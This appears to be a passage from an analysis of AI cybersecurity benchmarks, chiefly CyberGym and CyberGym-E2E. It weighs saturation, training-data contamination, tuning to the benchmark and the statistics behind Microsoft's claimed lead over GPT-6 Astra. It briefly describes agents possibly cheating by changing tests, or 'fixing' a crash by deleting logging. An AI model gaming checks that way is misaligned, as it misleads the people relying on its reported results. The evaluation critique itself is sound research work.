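The other pattern was a mismatch of formats, in which MDASH produced an input for libFuzzer when the task needed one for honggfuzz. OSS-Fuzz uses both of these fuzzing tools, among others, and test programs built for different tools may expect input in different forms. Microsoft regards the mismatched inputs as sound reproductions that failed on a technicality. Such failures would matter less to a customer, because an input for the customer's own program doesn't have to suit a particular fuzzer.

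MDASH's results on vague descriptions are more relevant to customers, because a real scan comes with no description. If MDASH goes wrong when the description is vague, its level 1 score probably overstates how often it would find the same flaws unaided. A run at level 0, which provides no description, would measure the difference.

Avoiding false positives also does little to raise MDASH's CyberGym score. Under the any-crash and any-of rules, submitting wrong inputs along with a right one doesn't lower a system's score. But the debaters can lower it by rejecting real findings, as they did in 10 of June's 52 failures. A version of MDASH with more lenient debaters might score higher on CyberGym but be worse for an engineer who has to read every finding.

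### Is level 1 still useful?

Scores have risen quickly, from about 20% at the benchmark's launch in June 2025 to 83.1% for Mythos in April 2026 and over 90% for several systems by the summer. The security company depthfirst argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that level 1 is now saturated, meaning scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate good systems from better ones.

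A benchmark can reach this point before anyone scores 100%, because some tasks are faulty. The company traced some failures to mismatched crash reports, limits of the test software, and contradictions between a task's description and its fix. It says the highest score achievable in practice falls in a noisy range, where the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than real improvement. The company doesn't say how many faulty tasks it found. It also sells a product that competes with MDASH, so it has an interest in playing down a leaderboard that other companies lead.

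Other evidence supports part of the argument. Wang and colleagues report that a manual check of 300 CyberGym tasks found that 96% had correctly passed the quality filter. If that rate holds across all 1,507 tasks, about 60 have poor descriptions. An agent might still solve some of those, so 96% is not a strict ceiling. TrendAI's 97% score suggests the ceiling is higher than 95%, but TrendAI also mentions "dead tasks" that nobody can solve because part of the test set-up is missing.

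TrendAI's 97% score illustrates the concern about tuning. The company developed its system over 60 rounds. The system stores the result of every attempt and reuses successful inputs on related tasks, and CyberGym averages eight tasks per project. About 30% of the successful inputs came from conventional fuzzing with good starting files and needed no language model. Much of this would be useful to a company that scans the same projects year after year. But the system would have no stored inputs for a customer whose code it hasn't seen before, and the score doesn't show how well it would do then.

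Microsoft did something similar on a smaller scale when it studied its May failures and rebuilt the pipeline before the June run. The changes may well help on other code too. Microsoft could have tested this by studying the failures on half of the tasks and reporting the new score only for the other half.

Newer models may also have seen the answers in training, because all the flaws and their fixes were public by April 2025. Wang and colleagues found no strong effect from this when they compared older flaws with 139 more recent ones, but they tested models from 2025. Microsoft's plan to reuse sample inputs from OSS-Fuzz creates another risk, because those samples may include the inputs that trigger CyberGym's flaws. Microsoft would need to keep those inputs out of any future CyberGym run.

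### CyberGym-E2E

As a better test, depthfirst recommends CyberGym-E2E, in which an agent has to find a flaw, prove it and repair it. The same Berkeley group made it, and *Agentic AI Weekly* (Berkeley RDI, 2026) presents it as part of a new public observatory for the security abilities of AI systems. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) describes 920 tasks from 139 open-source projects. The median project has about 613,000 lines of code in 1,811 files, while the median fix changes seven lines in one file.

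In the end-to-end setting, a task has three parts:

1. The agent searches the vulnerable code. It works in the same environment as the project's build tools, much as a software engineer would, with restrictions to stop it from cheating by changing the tests.
2. It creates an input. The evaluator checks whether the input triggers a vulnerability, and the agent can continue only if it does.
3. It uses the resulting crash report to write a patch. The evaluator tests whether the patch fixes the flaw and whether the program still works.

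If the agent fails at any step, it can try again until it reaches a time or cost limit. In a separate patch-only setting, the agent starts with a known working input and its crash report.

To check that the program still works, the benchmark uses tests written by the project's developers. In the guest-list program, an agent could stop the crash by deleting the logging, but a test that checks for the note in the log would catch this. The researchers took the tests from the version of the project with the official fix, so the developers may have added some of them along with that fix. That would make the benchmark stricter than one that uses only older tests. Le and colleagues found that nearly every AI patch passes such older tests.

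To prepare these tasks, the researchers first dropped about half of their original candidates because the notes on the fix were uninformative or covered unrelated problems, which left about 1,400. They removed another 15% because the flaw did not behave as expected. An AI agent then tried to find, build and run each project's tests, which reduced the set to about 800. A human expert accepted 74% of those, leaving 615 tasks, and the researchers have since added more. The resulting set favours well-kept projects with clear fixes and working tests, so a company's neglected internal software might be harder to repair safely.

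Shi and colleagues found that agents wrote patches well but struggled to find flaws and produce inputs that trigger them, which lowered their overall scores. Microsoft likewise found that proving flaws was MDASH's main bottleneck. CyberGym-E2E covers only flaws that OSS-Fuzz found, so, like CyberGym, it is biased toward memory errors that crash a program. It also allows repeated attempts, so it does not measure how many false findings an engineer would have to read.

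### MAI Cyber 2 Flash against GPT-6 Astra

Microsoft claimed in November 2026 that MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats GPT-6 Astra on CyberGym-E2E, but the difference is small. TrustList gives the scores as 92.3% and 91.5%, respectively.

Microsoft started with 905 tasks, 15 fewer than Shi and colleagues describe, and excluded 92 that overlapped with its model's training data. It was right to exclude them, but the remaining 813 tasks may include other flaws from the same projects, and training on one flaw in a video decoder, for example, could help a model find another. GPT-6 Astra's training data may also overlap with the tasks, so the net effect on the comparison is unknown.

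The earlier model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, scored 95.95% on CyberGym, which corresponds to 1,446 of all 1,507 tasks, so Microsoft apparently excluded none. The model card doesn't specify whether the model's training data had no overlap with CyberGym or whether Microsoft left the overlap in.

Of the 813 tasks, Microsoft's model succeeded on about 750 (92.3%) and GPT-6 Astra on about 744 (91.5%). If the two results are treated as independent samples, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about two points in GPT-6 Astra's favour to about three in Microsoft's. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise, but a six-task lead would be convincing only if the models failed almost exactly the same tasks. Microsoft's model failed about 63 and GPT-6 Astra about 69. If, for example, GPT-6 Astra alone failed 33 tasks and Microsoft's model alone failed 27, the split would be no more surprising than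 33 heads in 60 coin tosses.

GPT-6 Astra also seems to have had only half the reasoning budget of Microsoft's model, though TrustList's wording is slightly ambiguous. With an equal budget, it might have closed the six-task gap and taken the lead, so the result does not show that Microsoft's model is better.

Both scores are above 90%, five months after Shi and colleagues described the end-to-end tasks as difficult for the best agents. CyberGym-E2E may therefore soon have the same problem as level 1.

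TrustList describes the test results as a comparison between two models, and mentions MDASH only as one of the products that will use the new one. The 92.3% is therefore best read as a score for the model. MDASH's extra agents might raise that score, or its debaters might lower it by rejecting real flaws. Running the whole system on the same 813 tasks would show which.
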